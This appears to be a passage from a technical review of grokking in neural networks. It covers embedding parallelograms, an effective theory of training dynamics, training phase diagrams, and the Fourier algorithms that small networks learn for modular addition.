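Embeddings at random positions don't help the decoder generalise in this way. Suppose they are single numbers, with E₅ = 0.3, E₉ = −1.1, E₆ = 0.8 and E₈ = 0.5. Training on 6 + 8 teaches the decoder what to output at 1.3, but 5 + 9 gives it an input of −0.8, for which its output could be anything.

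### Parallelograms

When Eᵢ + Eⱼ = Eₘ + Eₙ, the pairs (Eᵢ, Eⱼ) and (Eₘ, Eₙ) have the same midpoint, so the four points are the corners of a parallelogram, with i opposite j and m opposite n. Liu and colleagues call (i, j, m, n) a δ-parallelogram if the two sums differ by less than a small tolerance δ. Two propositions connect these parallelograms to arithmetic.

The first is that when the training loss is zero, every parallelogram satisfies i + j = m + n. If the two embedding sums are equal, then

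Y_{i+j} = Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ) = Dec(Eₘ + Eₙ) = Y_{m+n}.

Two different answers almost surely have different random targets, so i + j and m + n must be equal. The outer equalities rely on zero training loss, so the proof covers only parallelograms whose two pairs are both in the training set.

The second proposition runs the other way. Suppose the training set contains (i, j) and (m, n) with i + j = m + n. Suppose also that the training loss is zero and the decoder is injective, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Then

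Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ) = Y_{i+j} = Y_{m+n} = Dec(Eₘ + Eₙ),

and injectivity implies Eᵢ + Eⱼ = Eₘ + Eₙ. The training data have forced a parallelogram into existence. Injectivity does most of the work here. A memorising decoder breaks it by returning the same answer at two unrelated points.

Parallelograms also imply further ones. For p = 6, training on 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 gives E₃ − E₀ = E₄ − E₁, and training on 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 gives E₄ − E₁ = E₅ − E₂. Together these yield E₀ + E₅ = E₂ + E₃, so a network that then learns 0 + 5 can answer 2 + 3. Adding 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 puts E₁ midway between E₀ and E₂, and adding 3 + 3 puts E₃ midway between E₂ and E₄. These seven pairs, a third of the 21 possible ones, leave only one arrangement, in which the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line:

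Eₖ = a + k·b.

(The paper counts eight pairs because 2 + 4 appears twice.)

To measure how close a representation comes to this ideal, Liu and colleagues divide the number of parallelograms it contains by the number that correct addition permits. They call the ratio the representation quality index, or RQI. For p = 10, correct addition permits 70 parallelograms. Evenly spaced embeddings contain them all and have an RQI of 1, whereas random embeddings almost always have an RQI of 0.

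The embeddings can also be used to predict accuracy, as the fraction of all pairs that are either in the training set or form a parallelogram with a training pair. In networks with p = 10 and one-dimensional embeddings, this prediction closely matched the measured accuracy across training sets of different sizes. Because the calculation uses the embeddings from the end of training, the match confirms how the toy network generalises, but the method cannot predict in advance which runs will generalise.

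Even when the embeddings lie on a perfect line, the model has no way to infer the targets of some held-out pairs. The sums 0, 1, 17 and 18 each come from only one pair. If the experimenter holds out one of those pairs, no training example includes the random target for its sum, so the model cannot learn that target however the embeddings are arranged.

### How the embeddings move

Predicting generalisation requires a theory of how the embeddings change during training. Liu and colleagues borrow the idea of an effective theory from physics, where a simple law for a few quantities replaces a full description. Their law describes the embeddings but not the decoder.

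They motivate it with a linear decoder, Dec(r) = A·r + b, where r is the sum of two embeddings. Gradient descent on the squared error moves r at the rate −ηAᵀ(A·r + b − y), where η is the embeddings' learning rate and y is the target. A second sum r′ with the same target moves in the same way, and subtracting the two rates cancels both b and y:

d(r − r′)/dt = −η AᵀA (r − r′).

Two sums with the same answer therefore attract each other. With standard random starting weights, AᵀA is close to the identity matrix, and it stays close if the decoder learns infinitely slowly. The attraction then acts like a spring with energy proportional to |r − r′|².

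Averaging this energy over the N parallelograms that the training set calls for, and dividing by the overall size of the embeddings, gives the effective loss:

ℓ_eff = ℓ₀/Z₀, where ℓ₀ = (1/N) Σ |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² and Z₀ = Σₖ |Eₖ|².

Dividing by Z₀ prevents gradient descent from lowering the loss by shrinking all the embeddings to zero. Multiplying every embedding by the same number leaves the divided loss unchanged, so Z₀ stays constant during gradient descent.

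Each coordinate of the embeddings obeys the same equations, so one coordinate is enough. Let R be the list of its values for the numbers 0 to p − 1, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ₀, divided by Z₀. Gradient descent on the effective loss then becomes

dR/dt = −H·R.

The solution is a sum of patterns, the eigenvectors of H, each of which shrinks at its own rate:

R(t) = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ e^(−λᵢt).

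This equation omits a term that comes from dividing by Z₀. The missing term stretches all the embeddings by the same factor, which doesn't affect their relative positions or how fast those positions settle.

Two of the eigenvalues are always zero. One corresponds to shifting all the embeddings together and the other to evenly spaced values, and neither change violates any parallelogram. If every other eigenvalue is positive, all the other patterns shrink to zero and the embeddings settle onto a line. The slowest pattern shrinks at the rate λ₃, the third-smallest eigenvalue, which Liu and colleagues call the grokking rate, so it falls by a factor of e in about 1/(λ₃η) steps. In their comparison, the theory's embeddings and those of a trained network both reached the line after about 3/(λ₃η) steps, when e^(−3), or 5%, of the slowest pattern remains.

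### A threshold near 40% of the pairs

If λ₃ is also zero, the training set permits some arrangement other than a line, and the effective loss does not push the embeddings out of it. Whether this happens depends only on which pairs are in the training set. For p = 10, Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random training set permits only the line, and found that it rises sharply when the set contains around 40% of the pairs.

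This figure comes from a rough count. Ten unknown positions with two left free require eight independent equations. Among training pairs that share an answer, each pair after the first supplies one equation, so the number of equations is the number of training pairs minus the number of different answers.

| Training pairs | Share of all 55 | Expected different answers | Expected equations |
|---|---|---|---|
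| 11 | 20% | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| 22 | 40% | 13.7 | 8.3 |
| 33 | 60% | 16.4 | 16.6 |

The expected number of equations passes 8 between 21 and 22 pairs. The true threshold is less exact because some equations follow from others and training sets of the same size differ.

The number of steps that trained networks needed to reach an RQI above 0.95 changed abruptly at about the 40% threshold predicted by the theory. Above that threshold, λ₃ grows on average with the amount of data, so the predicted time falls. The networks' step counts followed this trend but did not match the predictions exactly. The trend also agrees with the longer delays that Power and colleagues observed near the smallest workable training set.

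At the threshold, the data determine the line, but a network can still fail to find it. For p = 4, Liu and colleagues gave networks six of the ten pairs, enough to imply all three permitted parallelograms. Some networks formed all three and others formed fewer, depending on the learning rates and the random seed. In the p = 10 experiments, trained networks also usually fell well short of what their data made possible.

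Nor is 40% a general constant. A line needs p − 2 equations, which grows in proportion to p, while the number of pairs grows with p². The critical share should therefore fall as p rises. This fits the result of Mohamadi and colleagues that learned features need a shrinking share of the modular table, though their network and task differ from these. (A rival account of the critical size compares how efficiently memorising and generalising circuits use their weights.)

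### Four outcomes of training

The effective theory has no decoder, so it cannot explain why a network would fit its training set long before it generalises. To study this delay, Liu and colleagues trained the toy model under many combinations of settings and sorted the runs into four phases.

| Phase | What happens within 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | Training and validation accuracy both pass 90%, less than 1,000 steps apart |
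| Grokking | Both pass 90%, but validation accuracy does so at least 1,000 steps later |
| Memorization | Only training accuracy passes 90% |
| Confusion | Neither accuracy passes 90% |

The labels depend on the step limit. The best-known run of Power and colleagues, which generalised only near step 1,000,000, would count here as memorization. In *[Re] "Towards Understanding Grokking"*, Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023) reproduced the phase diagrams of the toy model, but argued that the memorization phase reported for handwritten digits was grokking with an even longer delay.

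Researchers still use the four phases, with different cut-offs. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) classifies a run that ends above 95% validation accuracy as comprehension if validation accuracy had reached 50% by the time training accuracy reached 95%, and as grokking otherwise. This rule measures the delay by how much the network had generalised when it fitted the training data, and ignores how many steps followed. The same study varied the modulus of an exponentiation table from 97 to 1,997. As the modulus grew, fewer combinations of learning rate and weight decay ended in memorization, until none did, as one would expect if networks can learn larger tables from a smaller share of their cells.

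For their phase diagrams of addition, Liu and colleagues trained models on 45 of the 55 pairs (82%). This is about twice the critical share, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failures. They gave the embeddings and the decoder separate learning rates, each between 0.00001 and 0.01, and applied weight decay only to the decoder.

The network memorised when its embeddings learned slowly and its decoder learned quickly. With fast embeddings and a very slow decoder, it eventually generalised, but slowly, because the decoder lagged behind. The best results came from embeddings that learned somewhat faster than the decoder. When Liu and colleagues fixed the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001 and varied the decoder's settings, a fast decoder with little weight decay memorised, and one with heavy weight decay could not fit the training pairs. Grokking occurred at settings between those that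 produced comprehension and those that produced memorisation, and they regard it as a symptom of poorly chosen settings.

The two propositions suggest why relative speed matters. Suppose the training set contains both 5 + 9 and 6 + 8. Gradient descent can fit them by moving the embeddings until the two sums coincide, or by changing the decoder so that it returns Y₁₄ at two separate points. Changing the decoder fits the training pairs but doesn't help with any others. Once the error is close to zero, the gradients that would have moved the embeddings are also close to zero, so a decoder that fits quickly can leave the embeddings disordered.

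Starting the embeddings closer together also favoured comprehension, as did larger batches. Weight decay on the embeddings made little difference. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), networks could learn even when every embedding started as the same vector. They could not learn when all the other weights started at the same value, because the embeddings then received no useful gradients.

In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) independently found evidence that embedding speed matters, but they gave a different reason for it. They trained a two-layer network with 128-dimensional embeddings on four algorithmic tables. The network generalised sooner on all four when the embeddings had ten times the learning rate of the other weights, but much higher ratios made training unstable.

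AlquBoj and colleagues note that an embedding receives a gradient only when its number appears in the current batch, whereas the other weights receive one at every step. They add that the embeddings and the first layer of weights multiply each other, so the size of each affects how fast the other learns. A higher learning rate would compensate for both effects even if there were no race to fit the training set, so we cannot tell from the speed-up alone which explanation is right. In the toy model, however, rare updates are an unlikely cause, at least in the runs that used all 45 training pairs at every step.

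### A circle in a transformer

Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 to test whether the same account applies to a more realistic network. Each number had a 256-dimensional embedding. They inspected the embeddings with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most. Plotting the embeddings along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional view of them.

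Liu and colleagues found that at step 1,000, training accuracy was 100%, validation accuracy was about 10%, and the embeddings had no visible order. By step 20,000, both accuracies were 100% and the embeddings formed a circle. A circle suits modular addition, as a line suits ordinary addition, because counting past 52 leads back to 0.

Two further results link the circle to the network's answers. When Liu and colleagues kept only the first few principal components of the embeddings from the end of training, accuracy still reached 99%, so the network was using a small part of the 256-dimensional space. Restricting the decoder also made the network generalise earlier. With enough dropout, which switches off random units during training, the network generalised in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared. Weight decay on the decoder also helped, although it had not in the toy model. Liu and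 colleagues suspect that the larger number of embedding dimensions explains the difference.

The circle may partly exist before training. In *Some thoughts on Grokking*, Kitouni projected the embeddings from every stage of a similar run onto the final two principal directions. A rough circle was already present early on, which suggested to Kitouni that training picks out a good arrangement and removes the noise around it. This evidence is weak because, with 256 dimensions and fewer than 60 points, almost any random set of points will look like a circle along some pair of directions. Embeddings that keep a trace of their starting positions will also tend to show a circle along the final directions.

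Other networks generalise without an obvious circle. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* includes an undated rerun of the modulo 53 task with a smaller transformer. A plot of the first two components of its embeddings was a shapeless cloud at the start, after memorisation, and after the network reached 100% test accuracy. The final embeddings contained four clean circles, each with a different step size between successive numbers, but the first two components captured only 29% of the variance and mixed the circles together. A shapeless plot is therefore not evidence that the embeddings lack structure.

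### Objections to the argument

The toy model is built to add the two embeddings and feed the sum, Eₐ + E_b, to the decoder, so it has to learn where to put the numbers but not how to combine them. Liu and colleagues defend this choice with a theorem that any function of two inputs whose order does not matter can be written as ρ(φ(a) + φ(b)). For example, the product of two positive numbers is exp(ln a + ln b). The theorem shows that the built-in sum does not limit which of these functions the model can express, but it does not show that a network without one would learn to add its embeddings.

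They also tried composing the six permutations of three objects, a task in which order matters. Here each embedding is a 3 × 3 matrix, and the model multiplies the two matrices before decoding. The threshold appeared again, at about half of the 36 pairs. But the accuracy predicted from parallelograms was only a lower bound on the measured accuracy, so these networks must also have generalised in a way that the index does not capture.

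The index has a more serious problem with modular addition. Place p numbers evenly around a circle of radius 1, for odd p. Then

Eᵢ + Eⱼ = 2cos(π(i − j)/p) · (cos(π(i + j)/p), sin(π(i + j)/p)).

The direction of the sum depends only on i + j, up to a reversal, but its length depends on i − j. For p = 53, the sums for 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 point the same way but have lengths of 1.94 and 1.99. No two pairs of embeddings on the circle have exactly the same sum, because every point inside a circle except the centre is the midpoint of only one chord, and no two of the embeddings lie opposite each other. With zero tolerance, the RQI of a perfect circle is therefore 0, the same as for random embeddings.

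A decoder can still read the answer from the direction of the sum by dividing the plane into wedges. Liu and colleagues acknowledge such solutions and suggest measuring distance by how the decoder treats two points, but they do not develop such a measure. They also note that the index is too strict in high dimensions, where a network may arrange a few dimensions well and ignore the rest. The quantitative predictions apply only to ordinary addition in the toy model. For the transformer, they show a plot of embeddings arranged in a circle and conjecture that the same principles apply.

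It is also unclear whether the structure causes generalisation in transformers. In the toy model it does, because coinciding sums guarantee the same answer. In a transformer, a circle could instead form because the rest of the network has begun to compute the rule, and training then pushes the embeddings into order. The timing does not settle the question. In a modulo 113 run by 575-lab, one clean circle had formed by epoch 4,100, but test accuracy passed 90% only after epoch 10,000, around the time the other three circles became clean, so one clean circle was evidently not enough for that network to generalise.

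Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) conclude in *A Survey on Grokking* that well-organised representations are not always sufficient for generalisation. They cite networks studied by Pearce and colleagues that had such representations and still failed on new inputs.

Changing the embeddings directly is a better test of whether they affect generalisation. In *Let Me Grok for You* (2025), Xu and colleagues made a network generalise sooner by giving it embeddings from a weaker network that had partly learned the task but whose test accuracy was still far from the best possible. Other learned parts of a network can also speed up generalisation. In *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, Jia (2026) copied different parts of a trained network into a new one with a related task. In one-layer transformers, copying everything except the embeddings helped more than copying the embeddings alone, but in two-layer transformers,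 transfer failed when the embeddings were left out.

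## What trained networks compute for modular addition

Reverse engineering gives more direct evidence on whether a network's features produce its answers. A researcher works out what a trained network's weights compute, then alters parts of the computation to test the explanation. Several kinds of network solve modular addition with a short trigonometric formula.

### Addition by angles

Each number a corresponds to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers 0 to p − 1 lie evenly around a circle in their usual order. With k = 2, counting from 0 to p − 1 goes round the circle twice. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the modulus needs no separate step because whole turns don't change the position on the circle.

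For p = 5 and k = 1, each number is 72° further around the circle than the one before. The angles for 3 and 4 are 216° and 288°. They sum to 504°, which is 144° after subtracting a full turn. This is the angle for 2, so 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5.

A network can represent the angle by its cosine and sine, cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are Fourier features of a. Two identities combine the features of a and b into those of their sum:

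cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Both require multiplying a feature of a by a feature of b, which no linear layer can do. (XOR needed a product for the same reason.) Once the network has these two values, a linear readout can score every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

In the notation W φ(x), the representation φ consists of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and the row of W for answer c consists of cos(wc) and sin(wc). For prime p, the score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c equals a + b modulo p. These are the scores for 3 + 4 modulo 5:

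| Candidate c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

One frequency gives the right answer, with a lead of 0.69 over the closest wrong answers. Adding the other frequency raises the lead to 2.5, because the wrong answers that score well on one circle score badly on the other. Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is larger. For p = 113, a single frequency gives the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, so a little noise could change which answer scores highest.

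Networks that receive Fourier features as input do not need to learn them. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) found in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* that such networks almost immediately learned every task that their restricted form could express, although they also had too little capacity to memorise.

### The circuit in a small transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that a transformer can learn this algorithm from one-hot inputs. Their one-layer transformer had 128-dimensional embeddings, 4 attention heads and 512 hidden neurons. They trained it to add modulo 113 on 30% of the addition table for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set), with strong weight decay. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but its test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000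 epochs.

Nanda and colleagues looked for periodic structure by applying a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each frequency. Of the 56 distinct frequencies for p = 113, only six were noticeably present in the embeddings. The rest of the network made significant use of five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies.

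The same five frequencies appear in the output matrix, which turns the 512 neurons' activations into answer scores. This matrix is almost entirely a combination of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Subtracting them leaves under 0.55% of the matrix's size. Each pattern corresponds to one direction in the neurons' activations, and the activations along these directions matched the predicted cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. Most neurons also specialised in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of that frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

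Such structure could still be a by-product of some other computation, so Nanda and colleagues tested it by ablation, removing components and measuring the change in loss. Removing any one key frequency from the answer scores raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was acting as noise. They also restricted the neurons' activations to the ten directions that the readout uses, which halved the loss. Keeping only the other directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. These results are strong evidence that the fully trained network depends on the Fourier features and on little else.

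### Three stages of training

Nanda and colleagues then turned two of the ablations into progress measures, which track how far the circuit has developed during training. Restricted loss is the loss when the answer scores keep only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, plus a constant. It falls as the Fourier circuit becomes able to solve the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. This removal would raise the loss a lot if the network relied on the Fourier circuit, but only a little if it relied on a lookup table, which would spread over many frequencies.

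| Stage | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network's accuracy on the training pairs does not change, but the rise in excluded loss shows that the network depends less and less on memorised answers. Test loss stays flat because the memorised component still disturbs the scores on new pairs. The sum of the squared weights falls during circuit formation and drops more sharply during cleanup. From this, Nanda and colleagues concluded that weight decay removes the memorised component once the Fourier circuit, which needs smaller weights, can replace it. On this account, the sudden jump in test accuracy comes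 at the end of a gradual change.

Both measures require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified from the fully trained network. Restricted loss at epoch 5,000 therefore uses information from epoch 40,000. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, says that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Such measures can show that a network was progressing towards generalisation, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when it will generalise.

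### Weights from a formula

If the Fourier account is right, we should be able to write down working weights without training. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, did this for a simpler network with one hidden layer, no biases and no attention, in which each hidden neuron squares its input. Each neuron has a frequency and three sets of weights: one for the first number, one for the second, and one for the answers. All three are cosine waves at that frequency, each with its own phase (a fixed shift of its angle).

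For one neuron, write

A = wa + α, B = wb + β, C = wc + γ,

where α, β and γ are the phases. The neuron contributes (cos A + cos B)² cos C to the score of answer c. Expanding the square gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

Only the term cos(A + B) contains the sum a + b. Multiplying it by cos C gives

½ cos(A + B − C) + ½ cos(A + B + C).

Gromov chooses α and β at random for each neuron and sets γ = α + β. The phases then cancel in A + B − C, leaving ½ cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the score in the worked example. Every other term keeps a random phase. Across many neurons, the terms without a phase add up at the right answer, while the rest largely cancel. A single neuron is therefore inaccurate, and the network's accuracy depends on having enough neurons for this cancellation.

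Gromov found that gradient descent produces nearly the same weights as the formula. In trained networks, α + β − γ clustered tightly around zero, and the hidden weights were close to periodic. These networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, because training can tune the phases to cancel better than random ones do. They also grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay, whereas the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained grokked only with some form of regularisation.

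A theorem by Morwani and colleagues helps to explain why training should favour this solution. As *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates it, the theorem applies to networks like Gromov's that have at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons and maximise the margin over the whole table. The margin is roughly the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one for weights of a given size. In such a network, every neuron must have a single frequency and phases that satisfy γ = α + β, and the network must use all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. The transformer used only five of its 56 frequencies, so trained networks with a different architecture do not always match this ideal.

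Replacing a and b with f(a) and g(b) extends the formula to any task of the form f(a) + g(b) modulo p, such as a² + b². *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends it to sums of more than two numbers and reports similar weights in a network trained to add four numbers modulo 11. Networks also learn multiplication, but Gromov had no formula for it. Multiplication of nonzero numbers is addition with the symbols renamed, so a similar solution should exist for the whole multiplication table except the row and column for zero.

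### Two algorithms on the same circle

Knowing that a network has circular embeddings is not enough to tell how it uses them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One used ordinary attention, which mixes information from different input positions in proportions that depend on the input. The other mixed the positions in fixed, equal proportions. Both learned circular embeddings and reached full accuracy, but they computed the answer differently.

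The network with ordinary attention followed the algorithm described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Attention helps because it can multiply one function of the input by another. The network with fixed attention could only add the two embeddings before its hidden neurons acted on them. It learned what the researchers call the Pizza algorithm, which works from the midpoint of the two embeddings, a point inside the circle.

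Take p = 5 again. The points for 3 and 4 lie at 216° and 288°, so their midpoint lies in the direction 252°, at a distance of 0.81 from the centre. The points for 0 and 2 lie at 0° and 144°, so their midpoint lies at 72°, at a distance of 0.31. Both pairs have the answer 2, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, but on opposite sides. To treat them alike, the network has to ignore which side a midpoint is on. Absolute values make this possible, since for any angle t

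|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

Doubling 72° gives 144°, and doubling 252° gives 504°, which is also 144°. A pair of ordinary hidden neurons can compute an absolute value, so this method needs no multiplication. The score for answer c is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. Pairs that lie nearly opposite each other have midpoints near the centre, so the network's predictions for them are less confident. Other frequencies compensate for this. At k = 2, the distances in the example swap, becoming 0.31 for 3 + 4 and 0.81 for 0 + 2.

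Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. When they kept only one circle in the embeddings of the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three, and its errors were concentrated where the Pizza formula predicts them. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles.

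They then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two versions. Among networks with circular embeddings, the algorithm they usually learned changed abruptly from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention for this change to occur. The task was the same throughout, so it does not by itself determine which algorithm a network learns.

Most of their networks did not clearly fit either description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy had embeddings that counted as circular, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Some embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms those networks use for future study. However, their test for circularity requires each of the first four principal components to be almost a pure wave,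 so it would also reject a network whose circles are clean but mixed together in those components, like the one in the 575-lab rerun.

### Memorising and generalising neurons in one network

Over the three stages, a rule replaces memorisation, but a fully trained network can also contain both. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) found this in *To grok or not to grok* by corrupting some of the training labels. A rule cannot produce a random wrong answer, so a network that fits the corrupted examples must have memorised them.

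In one experiment, a network with 500 squaring neurons was trained on half the table for addition modulo 97, about 4,700 pairs, with 35% of the labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay or other regularisation, it reached close to 100% accuracy on both the training labels, including the random ones, and the test pairs. It had therefore learned the rule for addition and also memorised about 1,600 random labels.

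Fourier spectra show how it divided the work. Gromov had introduced a measure of how far a neuron's weights concentrate on a few frequencies, the inverse participation ratio (IPR). If s₁, s₂, … are the strengths of the frequencies in a neuron's weights, then

IPR = Σ s⁴ / (Σ s²)².

The ratio is close to 1 when one frequency dominates and close to 1/p when the weights are spread evenly over all frequencies. In the network with corrupted labels, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios.

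Doshi and colleagues tested what each group does by deleting neurons one at a time. Deleting those with the lowest ratios first reduced accuracy on the corrupted examples, but accuracy on the test pairs and the correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. When they deleted those with the highest ratios first, the network could no longer apply the rule but could still reproduce the corrupted labels. Because the deletions changed one ability and largely spared the other, they are stronger evidence of what each group does than a correlation between periodic weights and test accuracy.

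Weight decay increased the share of periodic neurons. With enough weight decay, the memorising neurons almost disappeared, and the network gave the correct answer even for training examples with a corrupted label. Its training accuracy then fell to about 65%, the share of labels left intact, while test accuracy stayed at 100%. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output during training, had a similar effect on the answers, but it left the memorising neurons in place and reduced their output.

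A single set of weights can therefore contain both a memorising solution and a generalising solution, and test accuracy depends on which has more influence on the network's answer.

### Rebuilding the algorithm from a network that fails

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, argues that the rule can also be present in a network whose test accuracy is no better than chance. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, and were trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 97, with up to 30% of the labels wrong. In networks trained on clean labels, the input weights were close to square waves, which alternate between two values, instead of the cosines in Gromov's formula. The phases still satisfied γ = α + β.

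Swaroop then rebuilt each network from a few numbers per neuron. The procedure keeps only the strongest frequency in the neuron's weights for the first input and the phase of the strongest wave in each of the neuron's three sets of weights. It then replaces the input weights with perfect square waves and the output weights with perfect cosines. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out pairs over 15 random seeds. The last column is for a version that also keeps the learned amplitudes and biases.

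| Network | Own accuracy | Rebuilt | Rebuilt with learned amplitudes and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, end of training | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 30% wrong labels, end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Clean labels, training set just fitted | 0.00% | 85.2% | 55.2% |
| 30% wrong labels, training set just fitted | 0.10% | 67.6% | 46.5% |

To check whether the procedure itself supplies the algorithm, Swaroop applied it to random weights. Accuracy was about 1 in 97, which is chance, so the trained weights must contribute something, most likely phases that fit together.

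The experimenter nevertheless supplied much of the rebuilt model's structure. The model has ideal waves, equal amplitudes and no biases, and each neuron uses one frequency for all three sets of weights. These idealisations matter most when the network has just fitted its training set. Swaroop examined three networks at that point and found no neuron periodic enough to pass the threshold for structure. The average neuron scored no higher than random weights typically do, and only 16% of neurons had the same strongest frequency in all three sets of weights. Yet the rebuilt models were about 85% accurate, and restoring the learned amplitudes and biases lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points.

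The procedure depends heavily on the right template. With a different nonlinearity, the smooth S-shaped function tanh, the trained networks reached 99.6% accuracy but the rebuilt ones scored 0.8%. The trained networks' phases follow the same rule but can be off by a half turn, so imposing the template breaks a working algorithm.

Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has. The results support the weaker claim that the weights contain a faint trace of the solution by the time the network has memorised its training set. The trace was too weak to produce right answers in the network itself, and only someone who already knew the algorithm could have amplified it. Gromov's measurements also suggest that the solution builds up gradually, since the average IPR rose slowly from the start of training and much faster once the network began to generalise.

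### The same features in different encodings

A delay before generalisation might mean that a network has learned a different kind of solution. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that grokked with networks that generalised steadily, using the same data, architecture and weight decay for both. They switched between the two behaviours by scaling the starting weights, since larger starting weights favour early memorisation.

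On addition modulo 113, both kinds of network learned Fourier features, with an average IPR of 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning. This version of the IPR is near one half when a neuron handles the sine and cosine of one frequency. To compare how many weights the networks needed, Manning-Coe and colleagues set growing shares of the smallest weights to zero and measured accuracy. By this test, steadily trained networks with small starting weights were up to five times as compressible as grokked ones.

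That advantage depends on the settings, and it disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200. The most compressible networks, which could lose 95% of their weights with a 5% drop in accuracy, were also close to failing. Their average IPR was nearly ten times lower, which suggests that their Fourier structure was breaking down. Networks trained with 30% more weight decay did not learn at all.

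The learning procedure can also change how many neurons share the work. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. To count the neurons that matter, they measured the length aⱼ of each neuron's vector of outgoing weights and computed

effective neurons = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ².

The effective number of neurons is 256 if all the neurons' outgoing weight vectors have the same length, and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. With Adam, a standard optimiser, the first hidden layer had about 154 effective neurons. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients at every step so that each neuron in that layer received a learning signal of the same size, but with its direction unchanged, the number rose to about 254.

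Checks of the input frequencies and answer scores pointed to the same Fourier computation in both cases and ruled out the Pizza algorithm. In each network, a fitted trigonometric formula alone classified every held-out pair correctly. The network's own test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. The size of the change in neuron count depends on the measure. When Sager and colleagues weighted each neuron by its activity, the counts were equivalent to about 87 and 207 neurons.

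They trace the difference to weight decay. A neuron stays in use when its learning signal is strong relative to the decay that shrinks its weights, and ordinary training gives some neurons a weak signal. Adjusting only the decay for each neuron spread the circuit just as widely. The computation was still spread over nearly all the neurons when the network first fitted its training set, and became concentrated in fewer of them during the delay before generalisation.

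The widely spread circuit was more robust to the deletion of random neurons. When neurons were removed weakest first, however, the concentrated circuit could lose 62% of them before test accuracy fell below 90%, compared with 20% for the spread-out circuit. The concentrated circuit also learned subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for the spread-out circuit and 1,410 for a network starting from scratch, largely because it could use its idle neurons. A small circuit in a trained network is therefore partly a product of the optimiser, and its size does not measure how large a circuit the task requires.

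### Tasks where the right features are unknown

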